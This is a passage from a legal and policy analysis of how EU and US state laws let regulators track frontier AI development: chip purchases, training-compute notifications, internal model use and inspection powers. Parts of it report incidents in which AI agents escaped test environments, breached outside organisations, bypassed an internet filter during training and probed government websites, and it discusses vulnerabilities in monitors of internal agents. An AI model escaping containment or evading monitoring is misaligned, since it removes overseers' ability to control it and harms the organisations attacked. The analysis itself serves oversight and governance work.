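All these methods become less reliable when the company that buys the hardware is not the one that develops the model. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) notes that an earlier BIS regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, took account of arrangements in which one party owns the data centre, another owns the computing equipment and a third uses it. BIS never enforced that rule and has rescinded it, but such arrangements are still common.

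Meta announced in October 2025 that it had formed a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital to develop Hyperion, a data-centre campus in Louisiana. The funds own 80% of the venture, and Meta owns the other 20% and leases the buildings. The venture covers the buildings and their power, cooling and network connections. No regulator had to discover the arrangement because Meta announced it, but an unlisted developer that used a similar structure might have no reason to do so.

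A financing company can also own the chips. If a group of lenders set one up to buy the example group's 100,000 chips, the manufacturer's invoice would name the financing company, the lease would name the Texas subsidiary, and the training log would name the California subsidiary. An official with only the invoice would find a company that has no researchers and has never trained a model. A rule that adds together the compute of all affiliates would include this company only if it met legal tests of control, and a company owned by outside lenders might well fail them.

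Tracing the user is harder still when one of the parties may be hiding the user's identity. Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, was a major Nvidia customer and faced allegations that it helped to provide restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues, citing The New York Times, report that Commerce agents investigated it for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department placed Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies only in November 2026. The allegations remain unproven. Megaspeed's purchases were no secret, but investigators had to find out where the chips went and who used them.

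Regulators can avoid part of this problem by asking who may use the chips as well as who owns them. The new export rule does this. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as looking beyond the direct customer, so that it also covers a customer that trains models for a restricted company. Katten advises companies that finance or run data centres to review their customers. The rule also adds up capacity across linked data centres, which makes it harder to avoid the limit by splitting an order. An AI safety law could similarly require the operator of a large cluster to name every company with the right to run work on it. In the example group, this would lead the regulator to the California subsidiary, regardless of who had paid for the chips.

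### Whether training compute still predicts risk

Lawmakers chose training compute as a measure because, for models of a given type, more of it has generally meant greater capability. Caputo argued in January 2025 that this relationship was weakening. Developers were reportedly disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs and were running short of good text, while newer systems improved by reasoning at length before they answered. A law that counts the operations used in training would not capture gains from running a finished model for longer. Caputo's evidence of a slowdown came partly from press reports, and he acknowledged that experts disagreed about the slowdown.

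Part of the objection concerns computation that has moved from pretraining to later stages of training. California's and the EU's laws largely account for this shift because they count more than pretraining, but they still depend on developers to add up the stages honestly.

The objection is much stronger for computation used to run the model. From June to the end of September, while the example group uses its model only internally, the same 100,000 chips could perform another 4.2 × 10²⁶ operations at 40% utilisation. That is more than the group used for training, and under the EU guidelines almost none of it would count unless it produced training data or otherwise improved a model. Yet this computation may determine how many copies of the model can do research at once and how long each can work on a problem.

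This weakens the case for a fixed training threshold. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* described the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold as under review in May 2026. The same point is a weaker argument against collecting information on purchases, because developers use the same kinds of chip to train and run models. A report of 100,000 chips remains informative when the developer moves them from one task to the other, whereas a report of training FLOP does not record the change.

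But a count of chips is also cruder, because the same cluster could be used to automate AI research or to answer millions of simple customer questions, and the lease would look identical. An official who learned of the example group's lease in January would have good reason to ask what the group planned to train and how it would use the result, but would have no basis yet to judge whether the model would be dangerous.

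## Training runs

A developer planning a large training run for a model it intends to sell in Europe has to notify the European Commission, sometimes before the run has begun. The three American state laws don't require a notice for each model. None of these laws expressly lets an authority halt training. OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their training in 2026 by their own decision.

### Notifying the Commission

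Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Such a model is classed as having systemic risk, which places extra duties on its provider. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission "without delay" and within two weeks after the model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". The July 2026 amendments did not change either article, judging by Osborne Clarke's marked-up text.

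Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should estimate total training compute before starting the large pretraining run, because by then it has planned the run and set aside the hardware. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the two-week period for notifying the Commission begins. If not, the developer should track its actual and expected compute, and notify the Commission if the forecast rises above the threshold. The guidelines set a slightly lower bar than Article 52 of the AI Act, which refers to what is known. The Commission considers it enough that a provider can foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to reach the threshold.

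The notification can be very short. The Commission asks for the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the developer calculated it. The example group would report 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and its assumptions about chips, time and utilisation. The group would not have to describe the model's purpose or its own plans for responding if the model turns out to be dangerous.

A developer may argue in its notification that its model presents no systemic risk despite its size. The developer must prove this, and before training it can offer only forecasts, such as expected benchmark scores. The Commission does not accept planned safeguards as a reason to exempt a model, and the extra duties continue to apply while it considers the arguments. If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model as presenting systemic risk and fine the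 developer.

A developer can start training on the day it notifies the Commission, because Article 52 contains no waiting period and the notification is not an application for a permit.

### The conflict with the research exclusion

It is unclear whether the Act can require any of this before release, given the exclusions for research and development in Article 2(8) and Recital 97. The Act also defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. In February, a lawyer for the example group could argue that there is no general-purpose AI model or provider yet, so nobody has a duty to notify.

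The wording of Article 52 is the best argument that the duty to notify can begin before release. A very large model normally passes 10²⁵ FLOP during training, months before anyone can buy it. If the duty began only at release, the words "will be met" would matter only in unusual cases, such as a model already on sale that its provider intends to train further. Recital 112 also states that providers can know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold, which would be an odd remark if they had no duty until release.

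The Commission resolves the conflict by treating a model as the same model throughout its lifecycle, which begins with the large pretraining run. Any later development by the provider belongs to that lifecycle, whether before or after release. In its guidelines, the Commission also expected developers that were training or planning such models in August 2025 "with a view to placing the model on the market" to notify within two weeks of 2 August. On this reading, a developer's intention to sell the model brings the duty forward. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, likewise concludes that a notification may be due before training is complete, and therefore before the model reaches the market.

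The weakness of this solution is that a developer can easily deny its intentions, or change them. If the example group trained its model for its own researchers and decided only in September to sell it, it could argue that it had nothing to notify before then. The Commission might reply that the internal use already counted as placing the model on the market, which its *General FAQ* accepts for some internal processes.

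The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a developer that waited until release would risk a fine.

### When the example group has to notify

The example group plans from the outset to sell in Europe, so on the Commission's reading its notification can be due before training begins. If the California subsidiary completes its estimate on 10 February 2028 for a run starting on 1 March, the notification is due by 24 February, six days before the run.

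The group could postpone the deadline by estimating late. The guidelines require the estimate before the run, but they do not require the notification by then. An estimate completed on 29 February would give the group until 14 March, by which time the run would have used more than four times the threshold amount of compute.

The Commission could cite the same recital to reply that the group knew much earlier. A parent company that approves a lease for 100,000 chips in January presumably has a training run in mind. If internal emails showed that the group had decided the size of the run by 10 January, the notification would arguably have been due on 24 January.

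### What the Code of Practice requires during training

Under Article 55, providers must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that stem from "the development" of a model as well as its sale and use. They must also report serious incidents.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer can meet these duties. The Code is voluntary, but most of the relevant providers have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Developers that do not follow the Code must demonstrate compliance another way, and the Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models throughout the lifecycle.

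A signatory first writes a framework, a general description of how it will manage systemic risks. For each main risk, the framework defines tiers, based mostly on what a model can do, and describes the safeguards each tier calls for. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The signatory must also estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier any of them has reached, which gives the AI Office a rough forecast of models that do not exist yet.

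During training, the signatory runs lighter tests, which can be automated, at trigger points it chooses and justifies in advance. It can tie these trigger points to dates, training compute, stages of development or the tools available to the model. The example group might test a saved copy of the model every time training compute doubles. If the results are worrying, the group has to assess the model more thoroughly. The Code always requires a full assessment before release, but not at any fixed point during training.

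The table shows the deadlines if the group has signed the Code, needs a new framework and releases the model on 2 October.

| Date in 2028 | What the group must do | What the AI Office receives |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Notify the Commission | Compute estimate and method |
| 23 March | Confirm its framework, within four weeks of notifying | Nothing yet |
| 30 March | Share the framework, within five business days | Unredacted framework |
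| March to September | Test the model at its chosen trigger points | No routine report |
| 2 October | Provide a model report by the time of release | Test results, reasons for proceeding, description of training |

By the time the group has to confirm its framework, the run has used about a quarter of its planned compute. The AI Office may not see any test results until October, or until 23 October if it accepts an interim report and allows the maximum delay of 15 business days. If the group never released the model, the detailed report would never be due. Kwon and Casper note that regulators would then have to rely mainly on the framework and on incident reports.

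Incident reports have much shorter deadlines, and the duty to file them applies throughout the model's lifecycle. A signatory has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of the company.

The AI Office encourages developers to cooperate with it during training, and the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice". Officials could learn far more about a run from these informal conversations than from the notification, though how much they learn depends largely on how willing the developer is to talk.

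### What the states require in writing

In California and New York, a large developer must review its published safety framework annually and publish any material change within 30 days. According to Kwon and Casper, the two laws' requirements are nearly identical. The framework must explain how the developer assesses catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight, and how it decides that a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. A developer can meet these requirements without announcing the size, start date or data of any training run.

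The timing also differs from the EU's. The developer must review its risk assessments when it decides whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally", and both decisions normally come after the main training run. California's law applies to the example group from March, but no decision clearly requires a review of the new model until June at the earliest. Neither state requires tests at set amounts of training compute.

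Illinois adds a yearly independent audit to its framework requirement. The audit might reveal whether a developer followed its framework during training, but only afterwards.

In late February, an official in Brussels could know that the group was about to train a model using 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while an official in Sacramento would have only the group's public framework and no reason to expect a run in March rather than the following year.

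### Whether anybody can stop a run

The AI Office can have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but these powers apply only to the European market. If the Office used them against the example group in November, the Irish subsidiary would have to stop supplying the model in the EU, but the California subsidiary could keep training the same weights on the same chips.

The Office's power to require measures that reduce risk might extend to training. Because Article 55 covers risks from development, the Office could argue that it may set conditions on training, such as better protection for the weights or a pause until the developer has tested a saved copy of the model. The group would answer that Article 2(8) excludes development before release. That exclusion ends at release, so the Office would have a better chance if the provider were further training a model already on sale.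 The power is too new for anyone to be confident how far it extends.

The Code sets a clearer condition by allowing signatories to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. This condition applies during training, before the model has any customers. But the developer writes the criteria and decides whether the model meets them. The AI Office can criticise the criteria and check whether the developer follows them. If a signatory continued training after finding the risks unacceptable, the Office would have a strong argument that the signatory had violated Article 55 as well as the Code.

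California can seek a penalty from a large developer that promises in its framework to pause training at a certain level of danger and then does not pause. But the law does not require developers to make that promise. The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would not let officials stop a training run either.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. Axios reported in August, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that the pause lasted two weeks and affected work that prepared OpenAI's latest models for release. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

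Anthropic disclosed a similar problem at the end of July. Its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. A month later, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and sent a query to an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools. It promised to resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead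 linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

In each case the company chose what to stop and kept the decision to restart for itself. No authority is known to have ordered a pause or held a veto over the restart. A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed an industry-wide investigation to Reuters on 30 September, but an investigation does not give the agency a right to approve training runs.

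The legal duties most relevant to these events concern reporting. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the Hugging Face attack. If the incident qualified, a signatory of the Code in that position would have had until 25 July to send the AI Office an initial report, and California's 15-day limit would have expired on 4 August. Neither reporting duty would have required OpenAI to pause anything.

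The pauses weaken one objection to giving a regulator this power, which is that training is too complicated to interrupt. OpenAI stopped work at fairly short notice and could separate activities that involved tools from those that did not. The pauses are weaker evidence that developers will stop voluntarily whenever they should. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

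The incidents also show a limitation of the EU's notification, which contains a single compute estimate, usually submitted at about the time pretraining begins. The September incident involved an agent with tools, and training a model to use tools normally comes later. On the Commission's reading, later training by the same provider does not create a new model, so it would not require a second notification.

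### Safety cases before training

OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that safety cases should precede frontier training. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe under stated conditions. Regulators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long used safety cases.

A safety case for training cannot include tests of the finished model, because that model does not exist yet. The example group would have to rely on forecasts, results from earlier models and the security of its training environment. In February, the California subsidiary might argue that its agents cannot reach the internet during reinforcement learning, and that staff will stop the run if a saved copy scores above a set level on a hacking test. In September, an agent at OpenAI got around this kind of internet restriction, which is a good reason for someone outside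 the company to check the claim about internet access.

The requirement's value would depend on who can reject a safety case. If developers approve their own, they do much the same as signatories of the Code, who already decide whether their risks are acceptable. If a regulator has to approve the safety case, developers need permission to train, which none of the enacted laws requires.

### Models that change between assessments

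Even a good assessment of a model goes out of date, and Kwon and Casper argue that this happens faster inside a company, where no customers depend on a stable version. Staff can train the model further on the company's own code, connect it to more tools or combine it with other models. They can also turn one assessed model into several variants that then develop separately.

Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a developer assesses in January and then modifies every day in February. By March the system's capabilities may have changed substantially, but the developer may not have had to disclose anything, because it classed each change as immaterial under its own criteria. The next quarterly summary would come too late to influence any of those changes.

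If 20 successive changes each improve a model's score on a dangerous task by 1%, the total improvement is 22%, but a developer that considers each change separately never sees more than 1%. One remedy would be to compare each new version with the last one that was fully assessed, instead of with the previous version.

The Code is better than the state laws on this point because a signatory can tie its tests to compute or new tools as well as to the calendar. But the developer still chooses the trigger points during training. After release, the developer must update its model report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its safety justification has been "materially undermined", and it is also the first to judge whether that has happened.

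More frequent assessment costs more money. Kwon and Casper mention that compliance work increases with the intensity of oversight and that regulators or auditors need enough technical expertise, but they give no figures. For the example group, the cost depends mainly on whether training stops during the assessment. Suppose a full assessment takes three weeks, as long as METR had with GPT-5, and a chip costs $2 an hour. Leaving all 100,000 chips idle would waste about 50 million chip-hours, or $100 million. Testing a saved copy on 1,000 chips while the run continued would cost about $1 million, plus salaries.

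Testing a checkpoint while training continues is cheaper than pausing the run, but the results are out of date when they arrive. During the three weeks of testing, the run would add another 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly a quarter of its total, so the results would describe a much earlier version of the model. Frequent automated tests can narrow this gap, with the group pausing the run only when a result is alarming.

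At the same price, the chips for the whole run would cost $430 million, and even three full assessments on saved copies would add less than 1% to that. The cost of chips is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to regular reassessment. Finding people who can design the tests and interpret the results is probably harder, especially for a regulator that competes with developers for the same specialists.

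## Use of models inside the company

By June, the example group's training run is over, and the California subsidiary's staff and software agents use the new model every day. An official trying to judge the risk would want to know who can access the model and what it may do.

### Access and permissions

Most employees use an internal model the way customers use a released one, by sending it requests. Kwon and Casper describe a deeper kind of access, in which staff can rewrite the model's standing instructions, change its behavioural guidelines and connect it to other tools. Someone with this access could misuse the model deliberately or cause harm by accident with a badly written instruction. Access to the weights goes further, because anyone who copies them can run the model on other hardware, outside the company's monitoring, and train it to stop refusing harmful requests. The company could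 close that person's account but would have no way to recover the copied weights.

A single count of the people with access to a model would hide differences in what they can do with it. Suppose 900 people at a developer's California subsidiary can send the model requests, 60 can change its configuration and eight can copy its weights. A regulator worried about theft would start with the eight and the logs of what they copied, while one worried about sabotage would pay more attention to the 60 who can change the configuration.

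The model's own permissions, such as access to private code, are a separate matter. Charnock and colleagues suggest asking a developer which uses it prohibits. Their examples include putting code into production without human involvement, accessing customer data unsupervised and changing the model's own weights. Such prohibitions are hard to write when AI systems can instruct each other. A rule that bars a coding agent from starting a training run achieves very little if that agent can instruct a scheduling agent that is allowed to start one.

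The controls may also work less well than the company's documents suggest. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and, according to Charnock and colleagues, found several new vulnerabilities. An official who had only read a description of the system would probably have missed them.

### "Own use" in the AI Act

California's law mentions internal use explicitly. The EU AI Act does not, so Pistillo builds the case that it applies from several definitions.

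Article 3(11) of the EU AI Act defines putting into service as supplying a system "for first use directly to the deployer or for own use in the Union". A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority. The Act does not define "supply", but Pistillo infers from other EU product laws that it means making something available. The Act's definition of an AI system does not require outside users. On his reading, a developer puts an internal coding agent into service when it gives the agent to engineers in its Paris office.

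This is the strongest part of the argument, because the words "own use" would have almost no purpose if a company's own use never counted. But it depends on where the users are, so a developer could keep its own use from counting by withholding its internal tools from its European offices. In the example group, the Irish employees work for a separate company, so giving them access would probably count as supplying a deployer, without the need to rely on "own use".

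The provision on output is broader. Pistillo gives the example of a developer that runs an AI research system abroad and passes the results to its staff in Europe, who use them. The Act counts content, predictions, recommendations and decisions as output, so code would probably qualify.

Even if the EU AI Act covered a system used only inside the company, few duties would follow. The Act's heaviest duties on systems apply to listed high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and most coding agents and research assistants fall outside that list. The duties that matter most for a powerful internal model, such as assessing systemic risks and protecting the weights, fall on providers that place general-purpose models on the European market. Using a system's output in Europe does not obviously count as placing the underlying model on that market.

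### From an internal system to a model on the market

Pistillo extends the argument from the system to the model using Recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. He argues that this covers most internal models that do useful work, because they need tools, permissions and an interface to do it. On this reading, when the Paris engineers get their coding agent, the duties for the model inside it begin too. He adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover internal systems built on narrow models but exclude those built on general-purpose models, which are usually more capable and could do more harm.

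This step is open to challenge because it rests on a recital, which can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it. Pistillo himself relies on that rule when he rejects a generous reading of a different recital on research. A developer's lawyer could argue that the legislator wrote "putting into service" for systems, left it out for models, and cannot have meant a recital to restore it. The Commission could answer that the recital only explains what "placing on the market" means. Kwon and Casper accept the recital route but call the Act's key boundaries untested.

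Pistillo also considers a shorter argument, that internal use itself places a model on the market. The Act's definition covers supply for use "in the course of a commercial activity", and the EU's deforestation regulation extends a similar phrase to use in a trader's own business. By analogy, a developer that uses its model in its own business would already have placed it on the market. Pistillo doubts that this reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words, and the reading would leave little difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

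According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission counts some internal use as placing a model on the market. The Commission's examples include offering a model through a cloud service or an app, but also using it in an internal process that is essential to something the company supplies to others or that affects people's rights in the EU.

### The exceptions

The Commission took those conditions from another sentence in Recital 97, which exempts a provider that uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to what it supplies to others, if people's rights are unaffected. The exemption applies "in any case", which suggests that it holds even when the model is part of a system in service. Pistillo quotes the sentence in a footnote but does not discuss it in his conclusion. It is probably the best argument against him, because anyone who relies on Recital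 97 to bring internal models under the Act cannot easily dismiss an exemption in the same recital.

A model that sorts the company's own invoices is probably exempt, but one that decides which European customers to suspend for fraud is not. Models used for AI research are harder to classify. Kwon and Casper mention a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. A developer that relies so heavily on a model would struggle to argue that the model is not essential to its products. Its lawyer could still reply that people would have written the same code more slowly, and that "essential" means the service would stop without it. The case for exemption is stronger for a model that runs speculative experiments for a product several years away.

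The Commission has done little to settle this. According to Orrick, the Commission promised in its questions and answers on the Code of Practice to clarify providers' duties during development, but the guidelines contained no significant explanation.

Article 2(6) exempts only systems and models made solely for scientific research. Under Recital 25, other AI systems used for research remain subject to the Act, and "product-oriented" research is treated separately. If the example group uses its model for research in July and sells it in October, the group can hardly claim that research was the model's only purpose.

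The Act does not define scientific research, so it is less clear whether its research exemption covers a model that never leaves the laboratory and does only AI research. Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH describes scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and separates it from research aimed at developing products. By analogy, he would exempt a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study it, but would count a system that looks for ways to use chips more efficiently as product research.

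The analogy works better for purpose than for size because, as Pistillo concedes, the Large Hadron Collider is scientific research on an enormous scale. Scientific research is also a broad category under EU data protection law, including technological development and privately funded work. A developer may not know in advance whether a new training method will end up in its next product. The wording still favours a narrow exemption, but a regulator would find the boundary hard to enforce without access to the company's research plans.

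If internal use counts as putting into service, the exclusion for research and testing in Article 2(8) also ends sooner. On Pistillo's reading, the exclusion covers work done before the first use, whether inside or outside the company, so for the example group it would end in June instead of October.

The result depends on what the group does with its model while it is still unreleased:

| Use in July | Best basis for an EU claim | Strength |
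|---|---|---|
| Researchers in California run experiments, and nobody in Europe uses the results | None | Very weak |
| Irish staff use code that the system wrote in California | Output used in the EU | Good for the system, but few duties follow |
| Researchers in California use the system to build the product the group will sell in Europe | Internal process essential to a product | Contested |
| Irish engineers use a coding agent built on the model | Putting into service, then Recital 97 | Fairly good, unless the process is purely internal and inessential |
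| The system decides which European customers lose their accounts | Putting into service, and an effect on people's rights | Strong |

Using a model to build the next one is the internal use that worries safety researchers most, and it is in the contested row. It is also the easiest use to keep entirely in California.

### What the states receive

The American laws avoid most of this argument because they explicitly mention internal use. Under SB 53, a large developer sends its summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. In New York, the summaries go to an office within the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. Both sets of summaries are confidential, as Kwon and Casper note, unlike the transparency reports that developers publish at release.

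Neither law defines "extensively", although internal use requires a review of the developer's risk assessments only when it is extensive. The term could refer to the number of users, the hours of work, the degree of access or how much the company relies on the results. If the California subsidiary gives 40 researchers access in June and 900 employees access by September, it could plausibly date extensive use to either month. It could put off the review until the date it chose, and its quarterly summary before then might contain little about the new model.

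Incident reports must state whether the incident involved internal use. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. Both states require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California may share its incident reports with the governor, the legislature or the federal government.

Employees are another possible source of information. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel for staff who work on these risks and to give them monthly updates on any investigation. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent in New York. The European Commission has a tool for technology workers to report suspected violations confidentially, according to Financial Express.

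The yearly audit in Illinois could provide a further check. If a developer's published framework covers internal use, as California requires, the auditor could compare the framework with access logs and permissions. However, Illinois does not require a framework before 2028.

### What a useful report would contain

None of these laws specifies what a developer should tell the regulator in a summary of internal use. Charnock and colleagues propose questions in four categories and discuss the commercial and security objections to answering them.

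| Category | Examples of what the developer would disclose | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; their share of the computation used to run models internally | Competitors learn the research strategy and may speed up their own |
| Usage | Kinds of task; how long the model works without human steering | Competitors learn where the model fits into training |
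| Safety mitigations | Monitoring methods; whether staff have tried to fool the monitors | Attackers, or the model itself, learn how to evade them |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; planned responses to worrying behaviour | Embarrassment, which may discourage a company from examining itself closely |

They would handle most of these objections by having companies publish a short summary and give the details confidentially to regulators or trusted evaluators. Companies would report again after any significant change in internal use, and at least every 90 days. For companies unwilling to answer everything, they set four priorities: which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it would respond, how far internal capabilities differ from public ones, what safeguards exist, and how much human experts review changes to the training process.

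An official would learn far more from good answers to these questions than from a general statement that the risk is low, but the answers might not be true. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot easily verify a report, but think developers have little incentive to mislead because the frameworks they publish leave a written record that people can later hold against them. That record helps only once somebody discovers what actually happened. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI allowed a better check in 2026 when they gave METR access to their most capable internal models, but they did so voluntarily.

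### The July 2026 break-in

In the Hugging Face incident, two OpenAI models escaped while the company was measuring how well they could hack without the safeguards that normally prevent high-risk activity. EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced model that OpenAI had not yet released. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible.

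Better reports on internal use probably would not have prevented this. OpenAI later described the test environment as highly isolated, and would presumably have told a regulator the same in June. Charnock and colleagues' definition might not have covered the unreleased model, because it applies to models that do important work for the company and this one was being tested.

On 23 July, a spokesman confirmed that the European Commission had received a "notification" from OpenAI. The notification came within the Code of Practice's five-day limit. Anthropic disclosed its own three break-ins on 30 July. The next day, Commission officials told reporters that both companies had informed them before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

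Accounts differ on whether the companies had to brief the Commission. Financial Express, retelling a Reuters report, wrote that they had done so "voluntarily", but the officials' quoted remarks do not include that word. In November the Commission's vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, called reporting an obligation and confirmed that the companies had complied, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Her statement is the better evidence of the Commission's position. But a company can send a notice without accepting that the law required it, and neither company needed to resolve that question in July.

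Anthropic's case shows a weakness in any duty to report incidents. The company found its three break-ins only after it reviewed more than 140,000 evaluation runs, and Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review. The incidents dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. A deadline of a few days after the developer learns of an incident is of little use if the developer has not looked for incidents. Virkkunen made a similar complaint in November, saying that companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

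In July, the Commission could do little except ask, because its enforcement powers did not begin until 2 August. When OpenAI's notice arrived, the Commission was still negotiating with Anthropic over the terms for testing Mythos.

California's SB 53 was already in force, but it is unclear whether it required OpenAI to file a report. The law defines a critical safety incident mainly by death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has come about. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to bring out hacking, which is not quite the same as deceiving OpenAI, so a lawyer could argue either side. Even if the incident qualified, the Office of Emergency Services would have received a report but would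 have had no power to close the test environment. New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force.

In the autumn, the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry became public, and Virkkunen mentioned that several US states were investigating. In August, the AI Office had sent large developers general questions about security and monitoring. According to Virkkunen, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had occurred in Europe. That was more than three months after OpenAI's first notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December, citing unnamed sources, that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

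Any such case would have to address the exclusion for testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Some lawyers disagree, and there is little support for the official's reading in the text of the Act. Placing a model on the market means supplying it, and OpenAI did not supply anything to Hugging Face. The exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but that phrase more naturally describes a planned trial than an accident.

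Bloomberg's sources suggested a more promising argument, that the incidents amounted to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 Sol, so the Commission could argue that the exclusion for work before release no longer applied to that model and that the duty under Article 55 to assess risks from development continued through later tests. For the unreleased model, the Commission would first have to show that the Act covered it.

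## Documents, staff and premises, including those abroad

The AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models with one set of powers and the rules on AI systems with another. An amendment added the powers over systems, and CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* dates that amendment to 27 July 2026. Only the powers over systems expressly allow officials to enter an office, question its staff and seal its records.

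### Documents and technical access for models

The powers over models are in Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, with current text on the European Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93* pages. Under Article 91, the Commission may request the documentation that the Act already requires a developer to keep, and any additional information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. The developer's lawyers may send the reply, but the developer remains responsible if the reply is wrong or incomplete.

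If the documents do not show whether the developer complies, the AI Office may evaluate the model under Article 92. It may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, even if it has not requested documents first. In both cases, it must consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states.

Customers usually reach a model through an API, an interface that lets other software send it requests. An evaluator with only API access can do little more than ask questions and read the answers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, also allows officials to demand source code, weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. Their access can match what the developer gives its own employees. For example,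 if eight people at the California subsidiary can copy the weights, the Commission can ask for the same access.

The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logs that would record what the evaluators do, since the developer could otherwise see which dangerous abilities they were testing for. But security staff use the same logs to notice theft. The regulation partly addresses this risk by limiting the power to what a confidential evaluation needs and by requiring outside experts to follow security protocols.

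Under Article 93, the Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, or to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also order compliance with Articles 53 and 54, on documentation and representatives, but that clause does not include Article 55, on systemic risk. If the Commission concluded from documents alone that the example group protected its weights badly, it could fine the group, but it would probably have to evaluate the model before ordering better protection.

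In an emergency, the implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission needs preliminary evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. If the AI Office learned in September that the example group's tests had gone badly, an interim measure would be its best chance of stopping the October release in the EU. The group could object that Article 93 does not mention interim measures and that a procedural regulation cannot create the power to order them. The Commission would reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model's availability.

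### Inspections of AI systems

Under the amended Article 75 (official text on EUR-Lex), the AI Office alone supervises an AI system when the system and the general-purpose model it is built on come from the same provider, or from providers in the same undertaking. This includes an ordinary chatbot. National authorities instead supervise some sensitive uses, such as critical infrastructure and the courts.

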